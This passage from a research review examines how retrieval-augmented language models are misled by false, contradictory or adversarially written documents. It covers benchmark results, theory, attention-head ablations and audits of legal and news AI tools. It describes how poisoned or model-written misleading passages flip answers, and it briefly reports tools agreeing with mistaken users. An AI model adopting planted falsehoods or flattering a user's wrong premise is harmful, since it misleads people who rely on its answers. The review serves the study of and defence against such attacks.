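| none | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| false answer | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| number typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| off-topic text | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
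| all versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

False answers did the most harm overall. Every model scored lower with them than without retrieval, Opus 4.6 by only 4 points and Qwen3-32B by 53. The models differed even more on self-contradicting articles. Opus 4.6 scored higher with them than without retrieval, so it must often have picked the correct half. The other four scored lower, although the right answer was still in the text.

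Scores with clean articles are close to 100% because the articles state the answers directly. An article with a false answer contains a more direct error than most real documents do, so the percentages are best used to compare faults and models with each other.

*RAGStress* concludes that a model's accuracy without retrieval doesn't predict how well it resists false text. Its main example is that Qwen3-32B beat Opus 4.6 without retrieval but fell far behind it when given false answers. Opus 4.6's score without retrieval is odd, though, because it is 8 points below that of the older Sonnet 4. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each reply as the answer, so it may have scored some replies incorrectly. The conclusion still holds without Opus 4.6, since DeepSeek R1 scored lower than Qwen3-32B without retrieval but got 50.4% right when given false answers, compared with 29.9%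 for Qwen3-32B.

In the mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved articles were faulty, yet accuracy stayed between 74.7% and 95.0%. This is less impressive than it sounds because two of the four kinds of faulty article, those with typos and those with off-topic text, still mark the right option as correct. If the search returned all four kinds equally often, about 20% of the retrieved articles would have given only a wrong answer, and another 20% would have contradicted themselves.

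The severity of the contradictions made little difference except for Sonnet 4, which scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions and about 56% with both subtle and obvious ones. Nobody checked the severity levels with human readers, so its lower score may come from the way Claude 3 Haiku wrote the moderate versions.

### Health questions

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used web documents that human assessors had already judged, which avoids RAGuard's circular labels. A document counted as helpful if it was credible and agreed with medical consensus, and as harmful if it contradicted that consensus. The study covers 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. It also includes *adversarial* documents, which models wrote or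 altered to promote the wrong answer.

The models answered each question with one document at a time. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers on general health, then on COVID-19. The questions are neutrally worded.

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9 / 86.3 | 81.6 / 86.3 | 70.4 / 86.3 |
| helpful | 98.2 / 95.3 | 98.7 / 94.8 | 97.4 / 92.8 |
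| harmful, written by people | 37.7 / 70.3 | 43.4 / 80.2 | 36.0 / 66.2 |
| harmful, reworded by a model | 60.7 / 86.0 | 55.9 / 90.7 | 58.5 / 83.4 |
| helpful, with its facts reversed | 34.5 / 78.8 | 37.1 / 82.9 | 31.0 / 75.7 |
| written by a model for the wrong answer | 4.4 / 19.2 | 2.6 / 31.1 | 0.9 / 20.7 |

A single harmful web page lowered GPT-4.1's score on general health from 88.9% to 37.7%. The 88.9% comes from only 27 answers, and the true score could plausibly be as low as 74%, but the drop is much larger than that uncertainty.

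All three models resisted false documents about COVID-19 better than those about other topics. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models harder against misinformation about the pandemic than against, say, the idea that toothpaste cures pimples. The models may also have been more confident about COVID-19 before they saw the documents. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

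The wording of the question also affected accuracy. The researchers rewrote each question to lean towards the right answer or the wrong one. For a treatment that works, the version leaning towards the right answer begins "My doctor told me that" it works, and the other version ends "I don't believe that. Right?" For a treatment that doesn't work, the templates are reversed. With no document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general health questions correctly when they leaned towards the right answer and 66.7% when they leaned towards the wrong one. With a harmful document, the figures were 50.9% and 32.6%. The gap was smallest with a helpful document (97.4% and 93.0%).

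Amirshahi and colleagues' tables contradict their claim that every model, on every dataset, does best on right-leaning questions, next best on neutral ones and worst on wrong-leaning ones. With helpful documents about COVID-19, GPT-5 did worst on right-leaning questions (86.0%) and best on wrong-leaning ones (95.8%). With harmful documents about general health, Claude 3.5 Haiku did best on neutral questions.

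### Natural and synthetic falsehood

The health study allows the most direct comparison, because it uses the same questions and models for both kinds of document. On general health, GPT-4.1 scored 37.7% with harmful pages that people had written, and between 4.4% and 62.9% with the six types of synthetic document, three of which are in the table above. So synthetic documents as a class are neither more nor less misleading than human-written ones. Documents that a model wrote specifically for the wrong answer did by far the most harm, probably because they support it throughout, whereas a web page may hedge or mention a false remedy only in passing. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to rely on passages that models had written to answer a question over retrieved ones, even when the model-written passages were wrong.

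Harmful pages did less damage after a model had reworded them, which is harder to explain. If the rewording had kept the false claim intact, the scores should have been similar. Perhaps the model softened or dropped the claim in some of the documents.

Natural documents can also mislead when every statement in them is true. In one RAGuard example, the claim concerns job growth in the 2000s and the post gives accurate figures from 2024. A system that checked documents for factual errors would let such a post through. The simple edits in Fasolino's experiment and in *RAGStress* instead produce statements that are false, or at least contradict the right answer.

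Synthetic edits show what caused an error better than comparisons of helpful and harmful web pages do, because an edited passage can differ from the original in a single statement, while web pages differ in length, style and much else besides their conclusion. But the edits can be flawed. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,000 edited passages in *RAG-Stress* (a different study from *RAGStress*), and 88.1% passed all four tests: the passage had to support the intended wrong answer, keep the original relation between the things it mentions, read fluently and not give away the right answer.

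### One false document among several

A search usually returns several documents, and often only some are wrong. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave two models three passages per question and varied how many were false. The table gives break rates compared with using no passages.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
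|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

More than half of the right answers broke in the last row, but this can't all be attributed to the false passages, because GPT-4o's break rate with clean passages (first row) was already two thirds as high. The clean passages came from a keyword search of Wikipedia that included the correct answer in the query, and Yigit-Sert acknowledges that some may have been noisy or incomplete. The first false passage added only 4 percentage points to GPT-4o's break rate, or 3 questions out of 74.

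This seems to conflict with Fasolino's result that the model lost 35.7% of its right answers when one passage out of three was false. However, the two figures have different baselines. Fasolino counted only questions that the model got right with clean passages, which excludes any harm from the clean passages themselves. Fasolino also instructed the model not to use its own knowledge, while Yigit-Sert instructed it to choose the most reliable information when passages conflicted.

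Adding a correct document helps, but it doesn't fully undo the harm from a false one. Amirshahi and colleagues paired the most damaging type of adversarial document with a helpful one, using general health questions that leaned towards the right answer. GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of the questions correctly with the false document alone, 39.1% when the helpful one came first and 45.0% when it came second.

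When the prompt contained ten excerpts, the majority determined whether GPT-4.1 answered correctly. It was right almost every time with eight helpful excerpts and two false ones. With eight excerpts of the most damaging type and two helpful ones, it was right 4.35% of the time, even when the question leaned toward the correct answer. The majority always came first, so part of the effect could be due to order.

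The researchers also used a ranking program to select the ten excerpts from all the documents, and more than 90% of those selected were adversarial. This figure overstates how easily false documents reach the top, because adversarial documents already made up about 77% of the general health collection, with six for every helpful one.

### Do newer models resist better?

Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran the broadest test of recent models. They took questions that a model could answer without documents, gave it a passage with one statement edited to support a specific wrong answer, and counted how often it switched to that answer. One prompt let the model use its own knowledge to contradict the documents, while the other told it to put the documents first even if they seemed mistaken. The table shows results on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the answer in the passage.

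| System | May use own knowledge | Must trust the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| average of seven systems used through an API, including these | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| average of four models trained to use search | 37.6% | 48.0% |

The recent systems resist misleading documents much better than the small open models do, and the pattern is the same on medical exam questions. But the recent systems are probably also much larger, and the study includes no large model from a few years ago, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of size. Each system's rate also covers only the questions it could answer on its own, so the systems were scored on different sets of questions. Models trained to use search did worst, perhaps because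 their training rewarded them for relying on what they found, but they differ from the other models in other ways too.

Other comparisons had mixed results. In *RAGStress*, Opus 4.6 resisted false answers much better than Sonnet 4. In the health study, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 with harmful documents about COVID-19, but the two were close on general health. Both almost always followed the most damaging documents.

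A model can also resist false documents by ignoring documents in general, but it would then be hard to correct with a source definition. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report on answering scientific questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave highly relevant answers when the context was noisy, but drew them mostly from what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 on whether the cited documents supported its answers.

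The instruction in the prompt still strongly affects current models. Telling GPT-5.6 to trust the documents more than doubled how often it adopted the false answer, bringing it close to the rate for the small open models when they could use their own knowledge. This is partly because the prompt told the model to follow documents that seem mistaken. In a separate test of 500 questions, Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that the stricter instruction made two 8-billion-parameter models adopt false answers more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 points, without clearly increasing how often accurate documents corrected their mistakes.

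## Theory and studies of what happens inside the model

A model that answers correctly from memory but wrongly after reading a false passage still has what it learned in training, and the passage has outweighed that knowledge. The simplest way to picture this is as a sum of two amounts of evidence, one from the model's memory and one from the added text.

### Adding up the evidence

The sum uses *log-odds*. An answer with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. The formula below is an illustration and doesn't describe how any network computes:

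log-odds after reading = log-odds before reading + weight of the text

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9. The log-odds of the right answer are ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Text that supports the wrong answer adds a negative weight to the log-odds, and it flips the answer if that weight is below about −2.2. The table shows how a passage with a weight of −3 affects three answers.

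| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.83 |

If the illustration is right, the same text should change fewer answers when the model is more confident beforehand. An implausible falsehood should have less effect than a plausible one. When several passages support the same answer, their effects should add up, and text unrelated to the question should have no effect.

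Researchers have fitted similar formulas to the way models learn from examples in a prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the evidence from N examples grows with N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1, so each new example counts for less than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same form and gives the number of observations at which a model tips over to a new hypothesis:

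N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Here b is the hypothesis's starting log-odds and γ is the strength of the evidence. If the formula also held for false passages, a wrong answer with starting log-odds of −2.2 would need five passages to become more likely than not when γ = 1 and α = 0.5, but only three if nothing were discounted (α = 0). This is an extrapolation, because the formula comes from tasks in which models infer a structure from the prompt.

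### Confidence and plausibility

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran the best-known test of the first two predictions in *ClashEval*. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They then gave each model a document containing either the original answer or an altered one. To alter the answers, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replaced names with similar, made-up or comical ones.

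| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus followed false documents about half as often as GPT-4o but used correct ones equally well, so it wasn't just ignoring documents. In another table in the paper, GPT-4o's rate of following false documents is 30.4%, exactly half the figure above, and the rates for the other five models are also halved, apart from rounding. That table probably counts errors as a share of all conflicts, half of which involved a correct document.

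Confidence had the predicted effect, but it was modest. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the model's own answer. For every ten percentage points of added confidence, models followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. That is a difference of only 8 to 36 points between 10% and 90% confidence. The effect may be modest partly because token probabilities are a poor measure of how much a model knows. On news questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 47%, but it answered only 9% correctly. Wu and colleagues also didn't vary confidence directly, so the questions that models were sure about may have differed in other ways.

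Even so, confidence helped in choosing between answers. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without documents. They ranked each set of answers separately by confidence and, for each question, kept the answer that ranked higher in its set. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, although GPT-4o also rejected correct documents more often.

The evidence on plausibility is stronger because the researchers varied plausibility themselves. One question asked for the highest daily dose of olanzapine, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It answered 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Across all the questions, models followed a document less often the further its answer was from the correct one.

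### Where the sum breaks down

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the document with the false answer alongside four others that resembled the question. The model adopted the false answer 38% of the time, down from 58% without them. If the extra documents supported neither answer, they should not have affected the result. Gao and colleagues' account of attention, in which every passage takes some weight away from the others, explains the drop more easily.

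More recent work has found larger departures from the formula. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. They estimated the strength of a memory by how often the country's name appears in ordinary text. 17 of the models clearly gave the correct capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, frequency made no difference. Perhaps that model was trained on so much text that even rare facts are firmly stored, or perhaps word counts are a poor guide to what was in its training data.

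When a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence, all 31 models followed the falsehood more often, by a median of 19 points. This fits the idea that more persuasive text has more influence. But a paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false sentence and the question, also had large effects. Pythia-2.8B went from following the falsehood 29% of the time to 93%, while some Qwen3 and Ministral models followed it less often, by up to 28 points for Qwen3 and 39 for Ministral. Changing the wording of the question shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of answering from memory by as much as 95 points (the abstract gives 80).

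Neither text about plant cells nor a choice of wording is evidence about capitals, so the formula can account for these results only if "weight" means anything that shifts the answer. With a definition that broad, the formula no longer predicts much. It is most useful for comparing falsehoods of different strength in otherwise identical prompts.

### A formal theory of benefit and harm

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to derive when retrieval helps from the probabilities of single tokens. They assume that a model predicts the next token by inferring a hidden "concept" z, roughly what the text is about, and averaging over the possibilities:

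p(token | passages, text so far) = ∫ p(token | passages, text so far, z) × p(z | passages, text so far) dz

The retrieved passages share one concept, z*. The other concepts belong to the model's own knowledge. The theory also assumes that text follows a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends on an unseen state. It further assumes that every token has some minimum probability in at least one state, and that a separator marks the end of each passage.

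Under these assumptions, the weight of one of the model's own concepts, compared with z*, depends on a difference:

relative weight of z ∝ exp(−(benefit − detriment))

benefit = KL(p_R ‖ p(· | z))

detriment = KL(p_R ‖ p(· | z*))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts text drawn from another, and p_R is the distribution of the retrieved text. The benefit is large when the passages are very different from what the model would predict on its own. The detriment is large when the model predicts the passages poorly even after picking up their shared concept. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance from what the model already knows.

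The benefit and the detriment cannot be observed directly, so the main result replaces them with two distances. D is the distance between the model's prediction with the passages and the passages' own distribution. M is the distance between the model's predictions with and without the passages. The benefit outweighs the detriment when D is smaller than M, that is, when the model's output is closer to the retrieved text than to its original answer.

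The problem with this rule is that it does not depend on whether the passage is true. In the earlier example, a false passage lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to about 0.3. If the passage's own distribution gives that answer 0.1, then D is 0.4 and M is 1.2, summed over both answers, and the rule counts the passage as beneficial. Xu and colleagues justify the term "benefit" by considering perfect passages, whose distribution matches the truth. For a convincing false passage, the same quantity measures how far the model can be misled.

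They tested the rule on tokens that a model predicted correctly either with retrieval or without it, but not both. For three models with about 7 billion parameters, the rule distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 on Natural Questions (0.5 is chance). The best alternative, which compared the consistency of repeated answers, scored 0.56 to 0.70. The rule scored higher on Wikipedia text, at 0.69 to 0.82. The rule is a moderately useful predictor, but its success doesn't confirm the hidden concepts it is based on.

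Another line of theory treats retrieval as noisy in-context learning, with passages as examples that contain errors, and derives bounds on the resulting risk. *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (2026) takes up the idea of noise for fine-tuning. A textbook calculation shows why noise can make the same text helpful or harmful. Suppose a model estimates a number by giving weight w to the text and 1 − w to its memory. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, with mean squares t² for the text and s² for memory, then:

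expected squared error = (1 − w)² s² + w² t²

Retrieved text lowers a model's error as long as the weight w that the model gives it is below 2s² / (s² + t²), where s is the typical error of the model's memory and t is that of the text. If t is three times s, the limit is 0.2, so reading the text helps a model that gives it a weight of 0.1 but hurts one that gives it 0.5. The formula assumes that errors average out. Slanted documents break this assumption, and adding more of them would not cancel the slant.

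### Switching off parts of the network

These theories consider only the network's inputs and outputs. Other researchers have studied what happens inside it. The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, which lets them copy from the prompt. *Feed-forward blocks* process each position separately and seem to store many of the facts learned in training. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a component that raises one token's logit acts much like added evidence for it.

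In LLaMA-2-7B, Xu and colleagues found that attention to the retrieved passages peaks in the middle layers and falls in the last quarter, where the passages start to change the predicted words. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the gap between the remembered answer and the false one appears only in the second half of the network. Both studies observed models running normally, so their measurements suggest an order of events but don't show which components cause the answer. To test that, researchers set a component's output to zero and see what changes.

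*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes two separate groups of attention heads in the later layers, "memory heads" that promote stored facts and "context heads" that promote the prompt. Removing heads from one group made models rely more on the source that the other group promotes. However, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same head can promote both stored facts and the prompt.

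The researchers tested small open models on six kinds of fact, such as capitals and authors. Gemma, which has 2 billion parameters, answered 78.1% of questions correctly with a clean prompt, 11.3% after one false sentence and 0.2% after a coherent false paragraph. They then switched off individual attention heads in Gemma on the questions about capitals. The table lists the four heads with the largest effect on the one-sentence prompts and shows how switching off each one changed the probability of the false answer.

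| Head switched off | After one false sentence | After a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the prompt contained one false sentence, all four heads lowered the probability of the false answer, but when it contained a false paragraph, the last two raised it. The paper labels all four "context heads", although its own figures for the one-sentence prompts suggest the opposite. The effects of switching off heads were also not additive. After a false paragraph, the right answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

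Part of this pattern may be a side effect of damaging the network. When the false answer has nearly all the probability, almost any damage will make that answer less likely. That would help explain why removing nearly any component raised the chance of the right answer after a false paragraph and lowered it on clean prompts. But damage alone doesn't explain why two of the four heads kept counteracting the false paragraph. Li and colleagues could also restore most of the right answers by adjusting a few carefully chosen heads, so the paragraph had not erased those answers.

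Their mathematical model shows how one head could come to do both jobs. It is a transformer with two layers and one head in each, and it has two tasks: recalling the answer that belongs to a subject, and copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. Li and colleagues prove that such a network can do both perfectly. They also show that ordinary training produces the required second layer, if the first layer is already perfect and the attention is simplified. When a prompt contains cues for both tasks, the network copies if

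C₁ + ln C₃ > C₂ + ln C₄

and otherwise recalls the fact. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the copied token and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes out each answer. (The paper states the rule without logarithms.) This resembles the sum of log-odds, except that the terms are strengths left over from training, with no judgement of which source is reliable. If the first head is removed, the second stops copying and starts recalling, much as the roles of Gemma's heads depended on the prompt.

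### Any word in the prompt becomes more likely

A text can affect a model's answer without making a claim about the question. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models an unrelated or loosely related text followed by a sentence to complete. The text "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability that a model would complete a sentence about Greece's continent with "Asia". When the text was a single random word, such as "Promotion", that word also became more likely. The researchers call this *contextual entrainment*. Words from the text usually started at a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 and became 10 to 100 times more likely. False statements, such as "Japan is in Africa", had a stronger effect than true ones.

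Related text could also help. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but it favoured "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian came before the prompt.

Niu and colleagues found the heads responsible by training on-off switches to widen the gap between the right word and the distracting one, using as few heads as possible. For questions about capitals, they needed 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. The table shows average results on capitals left out of training.

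| | No distracting text | Distracting text | Distracting text, 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right word | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Gap | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the distracting word | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,289.6 |

This is good causal evidence that the heads produce entrainment, but it doesn't show the model's answer changing from right to wrong. The right word ranked first throughout, and a gap of 7.69 makes it about 2,200 times as likely as the distracting word. Still, the distracting text narrowed the gap by 3.1, which would be enough to overturn an answer with a probability of 0.9 if there were only one alternative. On questions about the colour inside a fruit, the average gap with distracting text was only 0.97, so some of those answers probably did change.

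Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much entrainment affects accuracy. They put a true statement about something else before each question, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. In the table, entrainment is the average rise in the statement's per-token log-probability as a reply. The other columns give accuracy. All figures are averages over six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

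| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| heads chosen for each type of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| heads shared across types (2–4% of all) | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Removing nearly all the entrainment recovered only 1.4 of the 16.8 points lost to the statement. This comparison somewhat understates entrainment's role, because switching off those heads also made the models worse at answering without any statement. The gap between accuracy with and without the statement (the last two columns) shrank from 16.8 points to 8.6, or to 10.7 when the shared heads were switched off. Switching off random heads also shrank it, to 14.6. Entrainment therefore seems to cause part of the loss, but much of it must have other causes. The base version of Gemma-2-9B, which has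 had no training to follow instructions, also strongly affects the average. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8% with the statement and hardly recovered.

Training to follow instructions made the models more resistant. When the statement was false and about the subject of the question, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 22.4%, while the instruction-trained version fell from 79.2% to 55.3%. As models grew, entrainment by true statements weakened, but entrainment by false ones rose slightly. The largest model Liu and Chu tested has 72 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much entrainment remains in current commercial systems.

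Entrainment also doesn't easily explain why Zhang and colleagues' gibberish changed answers. Entrainment makes a model more likely to produce words from the prompt, but invented words are not among the possible answers to an exam question.

### Giving a word a new meaning

When a prompt redefines a term, the model is supposed to let the prompt override what it learned, which reverses the usual problem. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry, with 1,244 questions, gave familiar words and symbols new meanings. For example, one prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. In every family of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and over half of the families ended up no better than guessing.

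McKenzie and colleagues suggested that larger models have stronger expectations from training and so rely less on the prompt. That explanation fits the trend, but they didn't test it by altering the models, and newer results make it look incomplete. Wu and Xiao report that on the same questions in late 2026, GPT-6 Astra followed the redefinitions 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinitions, both models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the questions. A strong expectation from training evidently doesn't have to stop a model from following a redefinition in the prompt.

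DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 63.0%. A general weakness at following definitions is an unlikely cause, because its predecessor, V4 Flash, did very well on Wu and Xiao's invented vocabulary when given the source definitions. The two sets differ in format and in how implausible the new meanings are. A trading desk may well use an ordinary word in its own way, but a definition that sets π to 462 is plainly false. If DeepSeek gives less weight to implausible text, as the models in *ClashEval* did, it would do worse on definitions like the one for π.

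Even a definition that a model follows can be fragile. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (October 2026), Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, a prompt might state that "letter" means "mouse" and ask the model to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. On average, such an instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

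The researchers then inserted one more sentence between the instruction and the completion. When it was an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs, "mouse" became the more likely word again. A sentence that followed the instruction, with a *letter* eating crumbs, changed almost nothing. Without the redefinition, neither sentence had much effect.

Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the instruction as evidence about the word's meaning, which later usage can revise. Entrainment could produce much of the same pattern, since in each reversal the more likely word is the one that the extra sentence contains. One result counts against entrainment. When the instruction was that "mouse" means "letter", adding the ordinary sentence about a mouse made "mouse" a less likely completion where "letter" would normally fit. This drop was not robust, however, and became a small rise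 with one of the alternative wordings of the instruction, tested on 56 pairs.

The study measured only word probabilities in one model, and Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Switching off the entrainment heads would help, because if the ordinary sentence still undid the redefinition, copying could not be the whole cause.

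## Observation of systems in use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the text that went into the prompt. In a commercial product, the company's search system chooses it, and outsiders usually see only the answer and a few links. If the answer is wrong, the search may have picked a document about something else, the document may be false or out of date, or the model may have misread a good document or ignored it and answered from memory. Field cases are therefore evidence about misleading text only when someone has traced the answer back to its source.

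### Legal research tools

The most careful tracing of errors comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three products that search legal databases before they answer: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025.

The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't select ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exams, others concerned points on which courts disagreed or the law had changed, and 22 contained a false premise. They graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as *hallucinated* if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked citations. Another grader relabelled 48 answers and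 agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| **Contributing causes, as a share of hallucinated answers** | | | |
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source doesn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
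| Model agreed with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A hallucination can have more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Multiplying them by each tool's hallucination rate gives the percentage of all questions affected by each cause. Poor search contributed to hallucinations on about 8% of questions for Lexis and 7% for Westlaw, and reasoning errors contributed to them on about 5% and 20%. Westlaw's tool found relevant material about as often as Lexis's, but it made many more mistakes with what it found. Its answers were also longer (350 words on average, compared with 219), which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

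Some of the misleading sources were real court decisions that no longer applied. Westlaw's tool once stated an exception to a rule about which claims a court may decide. The exception appears in a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The answer didn't cite the decision, which appeared only in the search results below it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool hides citations to overruled cases but keeps what it took from them, which would make the statements most likely to be false the hardest to check.

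In other cases the source was fine but the model misread it. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as current law and cited the decision that had struck it down. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced.

Unlike most field audits, the study included a comparison without search. GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to the chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three products hallucinated less often. But the answers that Westlaw's tool and Practical Law did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing those two comes closest to testing one model with and without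 retrieval. The comparison is still rough, because Thomson Reuters adds its own instructions and processing, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge.

Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate (LLRX, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, 2026), but it has not published the data. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations are free of hallucination, but a linked case can be real and still not support the answer. The tests date from spring 2024 and did not include the companies' newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé, so the percentages are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now.

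### News answers

The largest audit of AI assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

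That figure covers much more than the failure discussed here. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes answers with no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and some of those answers were wrong even though the source was correct. The report describes enough cases to show the range of origins of these errors. The last column is a judgement based on those descriptions.

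| Assistant | Error | What the source contained | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Presented jokes as evidence that Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute | A satirical segment from Radio France | Unsuitable source, taken literally |
| Copilot | Reported a current bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford | A BBC article from 2006 | Outdated source |
| Gemini | Listed "fentanyl-related items" among goods under US tariffs | A White House page presenting the tariffs as punishment for inaction on trafficking | Misreading |
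| Copilot | Named Francis as the current pope, and also gave the date of his death | A Wikipedia page about Francis | Misreading or memory |

The journalists began each question with a request to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have pushed assistants towards poor choices. An assistant asked to use Radio France material about Musk's gesture is more likely to end up with a comedy programme. The raters also worked for the organisations whose articles the assistants were using, so they knew the material well but had a stake in the result.

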